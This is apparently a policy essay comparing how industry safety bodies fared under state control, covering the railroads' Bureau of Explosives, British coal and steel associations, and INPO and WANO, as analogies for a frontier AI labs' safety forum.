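Aldrich (2011), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, explains why the railroads wanted an industry safety body. Accidents increased as they carried more explosives in the nineteenth century, and the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote some of the first rules. It had trouble enforcing them and felt pressure from its competitors, so it worked through the American Railway Association to get rules and enforcement for the whole industry. A railroad that turned away badly packed dynamite presumably lost the customer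 to a competitor that accepted it. People worry that competition could push the frontier labs to lower their safety standards in the same way.

The rules later became federal law, but the railroads still needed the Bureau. A circular for prospective members, *Some Advantages of Membership in Bureau of Explosives*, pointed out that the law required each railroad to instruct its employees thoroughly, and that publishing the rules was not enough to comply. The experience of all the railroads showed that "regulations do not enforce themselves". The railroads needed instructors and inspectors, which the Bureau could supply.

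In this respect the Bureau did more than the Forum does, because it checked its members and sent staff to inspect the freight.

Federal control strengthened the Bureau's authority. On November 5, 1918, McAdoo wrote in a circular that the war had greatly increased the volume and variety of dangerous freight, which needed expert attention. He called the Bureau "a recognized agency" of the Railroad Administration and said its instructions had his approval. Railroad officials had to promptly correct any conditions its inspectors reported as not meeting federal regulations. He issued the circular ten months into federal control, which suggests that some officials had been unsure whether they still had to listen to an industry body.

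What happened to the Bureau's staff and money is less clear. Its inspectors were evidently still working in November 1918, and McAdoo's circular did not replace its management or move its staff to another office. Recognition probably also allowed the railroads, under General Order No. 6, to keep paying their dues to the Bureau out of operating revenue, but this is an inference from the two orders.

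McAdoo had good reason to keep the Bureau. The government was now carrying its own munitions on railroads it was responsible for, and the Bureau already had people who knew how to load a boxcar with shells. Letting the Bureau act under his authority was easier than hiring those people into a federal office.

### The government's own Safety Section

On February 19, 1918, the Administration did create its own body for ordinary accidents to workers, the Safety Section. Its head was Hiram Belnap, who came from the ICC's Bureau of Safety, where he was chief. The section supervised safety work on every railroad under federal control. It told each railroad to set up safety committees and put someone in charge of the work, and it tried to find dangerous practices and teach employees to avoid them.

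In October 1919 the section ran a two-week National Railroad Accident Prevention Drive on all lines at once. A voluntary body would have had to persuade each company to take part. Official reports credited the drive with saving many lives, according to *Save Many Human Lives in No Accident Drive; Eastern Region Results* (1919).

The railroads' accident figures improved in 1919. In 1918 the railroads employed about 1.9 million people, and 2,759 of them died in accidents, or 1.45 per 1,000. In 1919 the rate was 0.86, about 40 percent lower. *Accidents Cut by Safety Work*, a newspaper article, reported these figures from the National Safety Council. In the Central Western region, 90 fewer employees died and 1,115 fewer were injured in the first three months of 1919 than in the same period of 1918, according to *No Accident Week*.

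It is hard to say how much of this the Safety Section achieved. The government ran the railroads in both years, so the figures don't allow a comparison with private management. The first months of 1918 were also an unusually bad baseline. The congestion that had led to the takeover cleared only by about May, and the Safety Section hardly existed yet. The National Safety Council credited 13 years of organized safety work, most of which the companies had done before the war.

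Total deaths on the railroads, including passengers and people on the tracks, also fell in 1919 to their lowest level in about 20 years. *Death Toll of Railroads Less*, which reported the ICC's count, quoted railroad officials who attributed part of the drop to the war, which had reduced unemployment and therefore the number of tramps killed on the tracks.

So the state could organize safety work across a whole industry, and probably did it competently. It relied partly on the railroads' own staff, since each railroad had to name one of its officers or employees to run its committees.

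### The merger of the technical associations

The railroads had many technical associations besides the Bureau. In January 1919, two months after the armistice, the director general had seven of them join with the American Railway Association in a new body, the American Railroad Association. The War Department lists the seven as the associations of:

- master mechanics
- telegraph superintendents
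- transportation and car accounting officers
- freight claims
- master car builders
- signals
- storekeepers

The new body had sections for operating, engineering, mechanical matters, traffic and transportation, and its purpose was much the same as the old association's. The main change was that all railroads under federal control automatically became members, whether or not they wanted to.

A single railroad association was useful to a government running all the railroads. Freight cars from every railroad were now going everywhere, so a repair shop in Georgia had to be able to fix a car from Ohio. The director general probably also found it convenient to deal with one association instead of eight. A government that took control of the labs might likewise prefer to merge the Forum, the planned Standards Authority and the signers' meetings under the September accord into one organization.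 The Forum's work could then continue in a larger body that its members had not chosen.

### After the railroads went back

McAdoo wanted Congress to extend federal control for five years as a fair test of unified operation. Otherwise, he thought the railroads should go back to their owners as soon as possible. Congress never granted the extension, and the *Transportation Act of 1920*, which became law on February 28, ended federal control on March 1.

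The industry returned to the old name, the American Railway Association, but kept the merger. The Online Books Page's *More about Association of American Railroads. Mechanical Division* lists proceedings of the Mechanical Division from 1919 onward, along with a set of rules for loading goods on open cars. The Master Car Builders adopted the rules as recommended practice in 1896 and made them standard in 1908, and the American Railway Association was still publishing revisions in 1933. The rules had lasted through the takeover, the merger of the association that wrote them, and the return to private ownership.

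The Bureau of Explosives is still part of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's present association. By 1940 the association also had a Safety Section, which published figures on deaths at grade crossings. It had the same name as the government's wartime section, but this doesn't prove that the industry inherited that section.

### The railroads and the four tests

The bodies did very differently on the four tests of survival:

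| Body | Existence | Function | Candor | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads' War Board | Ended in three days | The government took it over | Not tested | Lost |
| Bureau of Explosives | Survived | Continued, with more authority | Unknown | Doubtful until 1920 |
| Technical associations | Survived, merged into one | Continued | Unknown | Doubtful until 1920 |

The associations' independence was doubtful because McAdoo could cut off their dues. If the American Railroad Association had wanted to campaign against his five-year plan, it could not have used the railroads' operating revenue. The Bureau's instructions had force because McAdoo approved them, so it could not effectively issue one he opposed. Both bodies were probably independent again after March 1920, when their members regained control of their own revenue.

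Federal control largely removed two of the three fears that the Forum thinks keep companies quiet, fear of competitors and fear of lawsuits. A railroad's guaranteed income didn't depend on its traffic, so it lost little if a rival learned about its problems. Under another of McAdoo's orders, people suing over accidents that happened during federal control had to sue the director general, not the company. Fear of the government remained, and the government now employed every manager.

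It is unknown whether railroad officials spoke more freely. The Bureau of Explosives also depended less on candor than the Forum does, because its inspectors could open a boxcar and see a leaking crate without anyone admitting to it.

Three conditions made it easier for the associations to survive. The takeover was temporary by law, so nobody had much reason to break up an association that the companies would soon want back. The companies still existed, with their own boards and shareholders, and could become ordinary members again. The technical staff had also stayed in their jobs, so the committees could have much the same members in 1920 as in 1917.

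A government could arrange all three for the labs, at least on paper, but the results might be different. The railroads got their tracks back unchanged, but if researchers from rival labs worked together for 26 months, each company would get back employees who knew the others' methods, and no order could undo that. The delay would also matter more. The Master Car Builders' rules were more than 20 years old when the government took over, so they could withstand a delay. The Forum took only 20 months from its founding to reach its information-sharing agreement, so a takeover as long as the railroads' would last longer than its members took to trust each other with their secrets.

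## Trade associations when Britain nationalized coal and steel

Britain's Labour government, elected in 1945, intended to keep the industries it nationalized, whereas the American railroads went back to their owners after 26 months, as Congress had planned. Labour nationalized coal mining in 1947 and put the mines under a single public employer. When it nationalized most of the steel industry in 1951, it became the steel companies' shareholder but left them intact, with their own names and boards.

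The coal owners' national association immediately lost most of its work. The steelmakers' association continued to operate, resisted the public body that now owned its largest members, and outlived that body by 14 years. In 1967 another Labour government nationalized steel again and merged the companies, and the association ended three months later.

The coal and steel cases suggest that merging an industry's firms ends its trade associations, while state ownership alone does not. If so, a government could own several frontier labs without ending the Forum. But the two industries also differed in that the government distrusted the steelmakers' association and many people expected steel to return to private hands. An association can also fail because its members stop paying.

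### What the coal owners did together

Mine owners formed the Mining Association of Great Britain in 1854 to represent employers and act on bills in Parliament that might affect them. According to The National Archives' *Mining Association of Great Britain*, it later helped decide wages, hours and working conditions, and dealt regularly with the miners' union. It had a trade newspaper, a mining college and schools. It also commissioned research into how coal-dust explosions started and how to prevent them.

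The owners' practical safety work was mostly local. Explosions alone killed 7,500 people between 1850 and 1900, according to a history by MRS Training & Rescue, a mines rescue company. In 1886 a Royal Commission recommended setting up rescue stations, but the first one didn't open until 1902, at Tankersley in Yorkshire. The Nottinghamshire Mining Museum credits it to the West Yorkshire Coal Mine Owners Association. From 1908 the Lancashire and Cheshire Coal Owners Association managed a station at Howe Bridge that served its whole coalfield.

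In 1911, Parliament required every mine with 100 or more men to have a rescue station within ten miles. In Stoke, the North Staffordshire Colliery Owners' Association paid the entire cost of the local station through an annual charge based on tonnage, according to Staffordshire Past Track. The station trained brigades from the surrounding collieries, and each brigade had to be ready to go to its own pit or any other.

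A mine owner had good reason to help pay for rescuing a competitor's miners, since the next explosion might be in his own pit. The Forum's members warn each other about jailbreaks for a similar reason. The difference is that after 1911 the law required mine owners to have rescue stations.

### One employer for the mines

The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* became law on July 12, 1946, and created the National Coal Board. On January 1, 1947, the Board took over the productive assets and employee service contracts of at least 800 private colliery businesses, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by the National Coal Board*. The state already owned the coal in the ground, which an Act of 1938 had given to a public commission.

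Sources differ on how many mines were nationalized. The National Coal Mining Museum counts over 900 pits and says the Board took every mine with more than 30 miners. Museum Wales' *The National Coal Board in South Wales* counts over 1,400 coal mines, and also lists 140,000 miners' houses, some swimming baths and a holiday camp. The museums may be counting different things, perhaps because some collieries consisted of several mines.

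The government took over the mines, leaving the former owners with none to run. The National Coal Board now employed the miners, planned production and handled wages, so the Mining Association had almost no employers left to represent.

| Job | Before 1947 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Representing employers on wages and hours | Mining Association | National Coal Board |
| Selling coal district by district | District selling schemes | National Coal Board, with the schemes' staff |
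| Running rescue stations | District owners' associations | National Coal Board |
| Speaking for private owners on legislation | Mining Association | Mining Association, in a much smaller role, until 1954 |
| Commissioning research on coal-dust explosions | Mining Association | Unclear |

The Mining Association continued until September 23, 1954, more than seven years after the mines were nationalized, though the National Archives describe its role after nationalization as "very much reduced". It isn't clear what it did in those years. The former owners had compensation to collect, and may have kept the association partly to represent them.

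Less is known about the end of the district associations. The Board had taken their members' mines, so the tonnage charges that paid for stations like the one in Stoke could no longer come from private owners. The associations had little left to do, whether or not anyone formally dissolved them.

It is also uncertain who inherited the owners' research. The Board did take on government scientific work, acquiring the national coal survey from the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research in August 1947.

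Some small mines stayed in private hands, according to the Northern Mine Research Society's *Britain's Nationalised Coal Mines from 1947*. The Mining Association could have represented them until 1954, but there is no good evidence that it did, or that another body took over. They were tiny businesses, and few could have afforded much of an association.

### The rescue stations under the Coal Board

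The mines rescue stations survived nationalization better than the associations that had built them. They became part of the National Coal Board's service, as the title of Blunt's *The Mines Rescue Service of the National Coal Board* indicates.

The Board inherited good stations in some coalfields and poor ones in others, because each group of owners had decided how much to spend beyond what the law required. After 1947 the Board's service standardized emergency procedures. From 1957 station officers and instructors needed a certificate, which required practical tests and a written exam, according to the National Coal Mining Museum.

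The state could do this part of the associations' work, and seems to have done it more consistently, though the museum's brief account doesn't give a figure for how many more miners the new service saved. It helped that rescue, like the Bureau of Explosives' inspections, depended little on candor, because explosions are hard to hide.

The merger also put the operator and the rescuers in one organization. Under the *Mines and Quarries Act 1954*, ministers could by regulation require mine owners to provide and maintain rescue stations. The Board was now by far the largest mine owner, so one part of the state was setting safety duties for another. Before nationalization, the private owners had at least been separate from the government that regulated them.

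### Steel House before nationalization

The British Iron and Steel Federation had closer ties to the state from the start. Its predecessor was founded in 1918, after the government had closely supervised steelmaking during the war. In 1934 the government made a stronger association a condition of tariff protection, according to Archives Hub's *British Iron and Steel Federation (BISF) and associated bodies*.

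The Federation represented the steel companies, fixed prices and production quotas, raised levies, and closed surplus plants under government supervision. During the Second World War, the Ministry of Supply set up an office to control the industry and staffed it almost entirely with the Federation's people, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain*. The office resembled the commodity sections of the War Industries Board. Sir Andrew Duncan, the Federation's first independent chairman, became the first controller of the industry and later Minister of Supply.

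According to The Spectator (1959), the Federation's direct members after the war were ten "conferences", each a trade association for the makers of one kind of product, such as pig iron. Company leaders sat on its executive committee, which met monthly. The Federation's development committee examined companies' proposals for new plant.

Its trading arm, the British Iron and Steel Corporation Ltd., bought imported pig iron, scrap and unfinished steel for the whole industry. The name is easily confused with that of the public corporation that later took over the steel companies. A sister company arranged ore shipments in a fleet of specially designed carriers.

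The Federation also ran an Industry Fund, which raised money from companies in proportion to their output. The fund paid for shared research and training, and evened out the cost of imports. The Federation's companies bought foreign ore and scrap at world prices and resold them in Britain at lower, controlled prices. The fund covered the difference, so a steelmaker that had to rely on imports didn't pay more than its rivals. A steelmaker that left the Federation would have risked losing these benefits, and the Forum offers its members nothing as hard to do without.

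Labour ministers regarded all this as private government. In November 1948 the minister of supply, George Strauss, introduced a bill to nationalize steel, which he said would transfer to Parliament the power held by "the steel-masters in Steel House", the Federation's headquarters. In the same debate, the Federation was described as "a vast monopoly, or cartel" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1948).

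### The Federation resists

The industry's opposition began before the bill passed. In 1946 the government had set up an Iron and Steel Board to supervise the industry until nationalization, with members representing employers, workers and consumers. In the spring of 1949 every member except the trade unionists refused to serve another term. The Board's civil servants carried on without them.

The Iron and Steel Act became law in November 1949, but a compromise with the House of Lords delayed its implementation until after the next election. Labour won that election with a majority of only eight. The government then appointed the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain, a holding company for the steelmakers' shares, to take office in October 1950.

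Strauss wanted some of the industry's leaders on the Corporation and asked the Federation to suggest names. According to his account in Hansard's *Iron and Steel Nationalisation*, the Federation's executive committee refused because it thought the government had no mandate to carry out the Act. It warned that the Corporation would be unable to plan the industry without such people, and said it would try to dissuade anyone important he approached from joining. Strauss called this a "political strike". He filled seven of the Corporation's 11 seats with other people.

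Winston Churchill, the Conservative opposition leader, defended the steelmakers. He argued that nobody could blame a man for refusing responsibility for an experiment he believed would do harm. He also promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Act whether or not the shares had changed hands by then. The Conservatives lost that night's vote by 306 to 300, so their return to office was a real possibility.

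Strauss was a minister who had just been snubbed, and some of his account is complaint. But Churchill didn't deny that the leaders had refused, and a later company history, *British Steel plc*, also attributes the boycott to the Federation. Buying the companies didn't enable the government to make their most experienced people help run the body that owned them.

### A state shareholder in a private association

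The shares passed to the Corporation on February 15, 1951. The Spectator gives the number of companies as 92 and the National Archives give 94. John Freeman, a Labour member of Parliament, estimated that the companies controlled about 95 percent of Britain's steelmaking capacity.

The change was meant to be barely noticeable inside the companies. They kept their existing boards, though the Corporation could now appoint the directors. The Corporation wrote to the firms that it particularly wanted each to keep its "individuality". It asked to hear about major decisions such as hiring senior people from outside, as any private holding company would.

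A week before the takeover, Strauss told the House of Commons that 30 of the 33 members of the Federation's executive committee came from companies the state was about to own (Hansard, 1951). The Federation and its allied associations employed about 1,000 people on matters common to the whole industry. The Corporation had no comparable staff and could not build one in a week.

Strauss therefore described an interim period of perhaps three months. The Federation would continue to coordinate the industry, representatives of the Corporation would sit in on its meetings, and its technical staff would work for both bodies. Britain was rearming during the Korean War, so Strauss also needed a team to make sure weapons factories got their steel, and he appointed a director of the Federation to chair it.

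The Corporation's longer-term plan was much less favorable to the Federation. Conferences in which the state-owned companies predominated would report to the Corporation instead of the Federation, and would appoint a council, with its own executive committee, to advise the Corporation. The plan kept the companies separate but would have moved most of the Federation's organization under the Corporation. The Federation might have been left with little more than its name and its private members.

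Strauss complained that its leaders had "not been very forthcoming" in talks about this. He blamed the Conservatives for encouraging them to believe that the Act would never take effect.

The two sides settled in July 1951 on terms that left the Federation in place. According to Strauss's written answer in Hansard (1951), the Federation formally recognized the Corporation's responsibility for the state-owned companies. The Corporation got representatives on various policy committees and on the boards of the companies that bought ore and other materials. Some of the spending on common services also needed the Corporation's approval.

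This is the British case closest to the arrangement a partly nationalized Forum might face. The state's companies remained members, but an official from their owner now attended the meetings. It would be useful to know whether the private steelmakers became more guarded around him. Like the American wartime committees, though, they mostly discussed raw materials and production.

Duncan Sandys, the Conservative minister who later reversed the takeover, told the Commons that keeping the companies separate, with their "brass nameplates", preserved the appearance of private enterprise but not the reality (Hansard, 1952). He thought whoever controlled the money would end up controlling policy. He may have been right in the long run, but the Corporation didn't last long enough for anyone to find out.

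### The companies go back

The Conservatives won the election of October 1951, eight months after the takeover. They quickly ordered the Corporation not to change any company's finances or management, or the organization of the industry, without a minister's consent. In July 1953 they transferred the companies to an agency whose main job was to sell them.

The agency could sell the companies one at a time because nobody had merged them. It sold United Steel in November 1953, Stewarts and Lloyds in June 1954 and Dorman Long that November. By July 1957 it had sold five-sixths of the nationalized companies. In late 1963 the state still owned one, Richard Thomas and Baldwins.

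A new Iron and Steel Board supervised the industry from 1953. It could set maximum prices and block large new plants, but it could not make anyone build one. Labour members thought the Board was a front. Freeman predicted in Hansard's *Iron and Steel Bill* (1952) that the industry would again become a private empire "directed from Steel House". He pointed out that the Board would have no power to demand information from the Federation, which controlled the two big importing companies.

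Freeman was partly right. The Federation went on buying the industry's materials and presented the industry's long-term development program to the Board. Sandys admitted that his plans resembled a scheme the Federation had once worked out with the Labour government. But the Board had real powers over prices and new plant, and it had to approve the Federation's levies. By 1954 the Board and the Federation had agreed on who would keep the industry's statistics.

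### The merger of 1967

Labour returned to power and announced in 1965 that it would nationalize steel again. The Act passed on March 22, 1967, and on July 28 the 14 largest steel companies became the British Steel Corporation, with about 90 percent of the country's steelmaking, according to Tata Steel's *History of British Steel*. Thirteen had been private, and the state already owned the fourteenth, Richard Thomas and Baldwins, which it had never managed to sell.

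This time the companies were to become one organization, and the Federation ended on October 31, 1967. British Steel and an association of the remaining private companies appointed a committee to wind up its affairs. According to Archives Hub's *British Iron and Steel Federation Dissolution Committee*, the committee was to sell the Federation's assets and divide the proceeds between the two in agreed proportions. It met nine times and finished in April 1973.

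About 140 companies, including smaller steelmakers and steel processors, had stayed private. They produced half of the country's specialized steel. According to Archives Hub's *UK Steel Association (UKSA)*, they immediately formed the British Independent Steel Producers Association because they regarded the Federation's disappearance as inevitable.

| Job | Before 1951 | 1951–1953 | After 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
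| Speaking to the government | Federation | Federation, alongside the Corporation | British Steel for itself, the new association for the independents |
| Buying imported materials | Federation's trading companies | The same companies, with the Corporation on their boards | British Steel for its own works, presumably |
| Planning new plant | Federation, under government supervision | The Corporation by law, though it had little time to do it | British Steel for its own works |
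| Research | British Iron and Steel Research Association | The same association | British Steel's laboratories |

The last row shows the clearest case of a merged company absorbing a shared service. The research association dated from 1945 and had laboratories in Sheffield and Swansea. In 1967 it became the Inter-Group Laboratories of British Steel, according to Grace's Guide's *British Iron and Steel Research Association*. After that, an independent steelmaker that wanted research would presumably have had to ask its biggest competitor, pay for its own, or do without.

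The British Steel Producers' Conference, a member body of the Federation made up of associations for particular products, outlasted the rest of the Federation. It lasted until March 1970, almost three years after the merger, according to Archives Hub's *British Steel Producers' Conference (BSPC)*. Perhaps it still had business to finish, or perhaps the old companies kept behaving like separate firms inside British Steel for a while.

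### Was it the merger?

The three takeovers fit the merger explanation well:

| | Coal, 1947 | Steel, 1951 | Steel, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state own most of the industry? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it merge the companies or their assets? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had the main opposition party promised to reverse it? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| What happened to the main association? | Most of its work ended in 1947, and it closed in 1954 | It survived | It closed within three months |

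Merging the companies left their associations with less to do. The Mining Association had represented hundreds of employers in wage talks, but after 1947 coal had only one major employer. The Federation had decided which company would build a new plant, and after 1967 British Steel's managers could make that decision themselves.

Political hostility doesn't explain the pattern. The Federation survived the first steel takeover but not the second, even though ministers were openly hostile to it between 1948 and 1951, when they accused it of running a cartel and sabotaging an Act of Parliament. They disliked it but needed its staff, its knowledge and its ore ships. The government in 1967 may have disliked the Federation just as much, but it let British Steel share the proceeds with a new private association, which a government determined to get rid of steel associations would probably not have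 done.

The expected return of private ownership is a much better rival explanation. By the early 1950s the Conservatives intended to reverse only two of Labour's nationalizations, steel and part of transport. The steelmakers could therefore refuse to cooperate and wait for an election, as Strauss complained they were doing, while the coal owners had no prospect of getting their mines back. If Labour had won in October 1951, the Corporation could have returned to its plan to make the conferences report to it, and the Federation might have lost most of its functions without a merger.

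This explanation also overlaps with the merger explanation. The Conservatives could sell the steel companies so easily because Labour had kept them intact. Merged frontier labs would be hard to separate again, so their industry body would have less reason to keep going in the hope of privatization. British Steel returned to private ownership only in 1988, as a single company, and the Federation was not revived.

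Loss of fee income explains how an association ends but not why. In coal, the tonnage that had funded the owners' associations passed to the Board overnight. In 1967, companies that made about 90 percent of the country's steel stopped being separate members of the Federation. But the Federation had carried on in 1951, when state-owned companies made about 95 percent of the steel. The Corporation then owned almost all the companies that paid the levies and could presumably have told them to stop paying. Instead, it agreed to approve some of the spending, a gentler form of McAdoo's power over the American railroad associations' dues. So an association can keep enough income when the state owns nearly all its fee-payers, if those companies still need what it does.

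The independents' association complicates the claim that only merger matters. British Steel was one merged company both before and after its sale to private owners in 1988, but it joined the association only in 1993. The independents bought from British Steel while competing with it, and the archive's history attributes the delay to the resulting tensions, which had eased by 1993. State ownership may have made them worse, since a small steelmaker had reason to worry about sharing an association with a competitor that could call on the Treasury. When British Steel joined, the members dropped "Independent" from the association's name.

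## Safety bodies with state-owned members

British Steel joined the independent steelmakers' association only after the state had sold it. In nuclear power, by contrast, state-owned companies have for decades let engineers from private operators and from other governments' companies inspect their reactors and point out mistakes. Some of these companies belong to governments that are on very bad terms with each other.

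The last step in the argument that the Forum would end is the claim that a state will not let its labs do safety work outside government. States sometimes let their nuclear operators do this. Whether a state would let a frontier lab do the same depends on why the arrangement works in nuclear power, and some of those reasons don't apply to AI.

### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, wrote one of the fullest outside descriptions of it.

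INPO relies on peer review, in which staff from other operators inspect an operator's safety practices. When the commission examined INPO, a team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its findings. It watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at whether the plant learned from its mistakes.

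INPO has since become more selective in how it reviews plants. It describes its approach in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Since 2021, full reviews by 18 to 25 people have alternated with smaller visits, whose team size depends on the plant's performance. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and it expected the industry to lend it 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million, more than 35 times the Forum's revenue.

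INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 percent of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a conference each November, the INPO president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

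The chief executives therefore pay unusual attention to their reactors. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units but was less clear about a pair of its coal units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nothing in the Forum's published work would require a lab's chief executive to explain a bad safety record to five competitors.

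INPO can put heavy pressure on the people who run a nuclear plant, although it has no legal power to close one. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

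INPO can also suspend a member, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance, but it had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO's grades also get much of their influence from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants. It can see the grades and charges lower premiums to plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and when the commission reported, none had tried.

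### Sharing next to a regulator

INPO's members must keep its reports inside their companies. They are supposed to use what they learn to improve their plants, not to gain a commercial advantage. The Forum's list of nine permitted uses is a longer version of this rule. The utilities kept to INPO's rules even after deregulation made some of them competitors.

Confidentiality has a limit, however. If INPO finds something that federal rules require a plant to report, it tells the plant's management. If the company still doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

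The Forum stays out of mandatory reporting because it thinks companies will share less if sharing can lead to a penalty. INPO agrees that frank conversations depend on privacy. But its members have been overseen by both a powerful regulator and an industry inspectorate for more than 45 years, and they still send INPO detailed accounts of their equipment failures and operating mistakes. So a duty to report doesn't have to end voluntary sharing. It probably helps that everyone knows in advance which findings will reach the government.

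The NRC also benefits from INPO's work. It uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO-backed accreditation of utilities' training programs as meeting a federal rule. According to GAO (1991), Congressmen Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey asked for a review of the relationship in 1990 because they believed INPO's evaluations could be a useful source of information if the NRC used them properly.

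A regulator may come to depend too much on such a body. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer federal inspections. The oil spill commission had warned that self-policing could supplement government oversight but never replace it, citing investment banks that assessed their own risks before the crash of 2008.

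### Why utilities put up with it

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. In passages that the oil spill commission quotes, Rees reports that officials described each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". Afterwards the utilities united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". They were hostages of each other because a meltdown at one careless company would turn the public and Congress against all of them, even those that ran their own reactors perfectly.

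The Price-Anderson Act also makes every licensed nuclear operator pay an extra premium after a major accident at anyone's plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post about insurance for AI. When INPO's president privately reads out a competitor's grade to the chief executives, they are therefore hearing about a financial risk to their own companies. According to the commission, they sometimes offer to lend the struggling plant some of their staff.

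Self-interest, rather than goodwill, seems to hold INPO together. Its members can't protect their own businesses without inspecting one another's, so each accepts inspection in return.

### Whether the plants became safer

American nuclear plants became much safer and more productive after INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91 percent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had each fallen by a factor of seven. Median output was above 93 percent at the end of 2024.

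INPO published these figures itself, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effect and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model is useful, but it can't replace a comparison group.

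During its first 15 years, INPO sometimes persuaded companies to shut down a plant or delay its start-up until they had fixed a safety problem, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO had been evaluating for years, found that the lid of the reactor vessel had corroded badly. INPO later called the episode a defining moment that showed what happens when a plant neglects its safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigor or skepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. On balance INPO has probably made American reactors safer, though nobody knows by how much.

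### The Tennessee Valley Authority

One INPO member, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), belongs to the federal government. Congress created it in 1933 as a public corporation, and the president appoints its board. It seems to meet all three conditions of the *Lebron* test for whether a corporation counts as part of the government. Presidents also use their power over the TVA. The Associated Press (2025) reported that President Trump had removed a TVA director without giving a reason, less than a week before the board chose a new chief executive.

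The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, runs three nuclear plants, Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Management* (2026). Every organization licensed to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged continuously to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, according to INPO's account in the NRC report. TVA was already running Browns Ferry when INPO began, so it has been a member from the start, on the same terms as the private utilities. INPO tells members to resolve for themselves any conflicts between its standards and outside constraints such as labor agreements, and the available accounts mention no exemption for TVA.

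The NRC also regulates TVA as it does any other operator. In April the NRC (2026) announced a virtual meeting to discuss the performance of TVA's three plants. If some of the Forum's members became federal corporations, it would need the same arrangement, in which one part of the government regulates another and an industry body also inspects the regulated part.

TVA's reactors have performed poorly at times despite its membership. *TVA's Bad Nuclear Report Cards* compared them with similar reactors of the same age that another company ran under the same NRC regional office. TVA's did worse, so Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, blamed its management. This was one critic's reading of one period, but it suggests that neither public ownership nor peer review guarantees good results.

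The oil spill commission describes a coal ash disaster at TVA, a federal corporation. Electric utilities had fought off regulation of coal ash, and the government then deferred to a voluntary industry plan for managing it. In 2008 a TVA dam holding coal ash gave way in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. INPO had inspected TVA's reactors for decades, but its ash ponds had neither an inspectorate like INPO nor a federal regulator like the NRC.

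TVA is still a fairly easy case. It sells most of its power in its own region, so it competes little with other members, and its reactors make electricity. The government has not brought its other reactors into INPO in the same way. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026) that INPO has historically had little to do with the design and operation of reactors at Energy Department sites. The Navy has its own safety system for its nuclear submarines.

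If the federal government ran a frontier lab mainly to provide a public service, officials would have little reason to keep it out of the Forum. They would probably be more inclined to keep it out if they wanted the lab for weapons and intelligence.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, nuclear operators around the world also accepted that an accident at one plant could harm them all, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It has a London office and regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and is developing another in Shanghai. Teams from other operators visit members' plants for peer reviews, much as in the United States, using standards that WANO and INPO publish jointly.

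State ownership is normal in WANO. EDF, which runs all of France's reactors, has belonged entirely to the French state since 2023. Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's, is part of the state corporation Rosatom. INPO runs the Atlanta center, whose members outside the United States are:

- Bruce Power, Ontario Power Generation and New Brunswick Power in Canada
- Nuclearelectrica in Romania
- China Huaneng Group and State Power Investment Corporation in China
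- the Comisión Federal de Electricidad in Mexico
- the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company in the United Arab Emirates
- Eskom in South Africa

Governments own all or most of every company on the list except Bruce Power.

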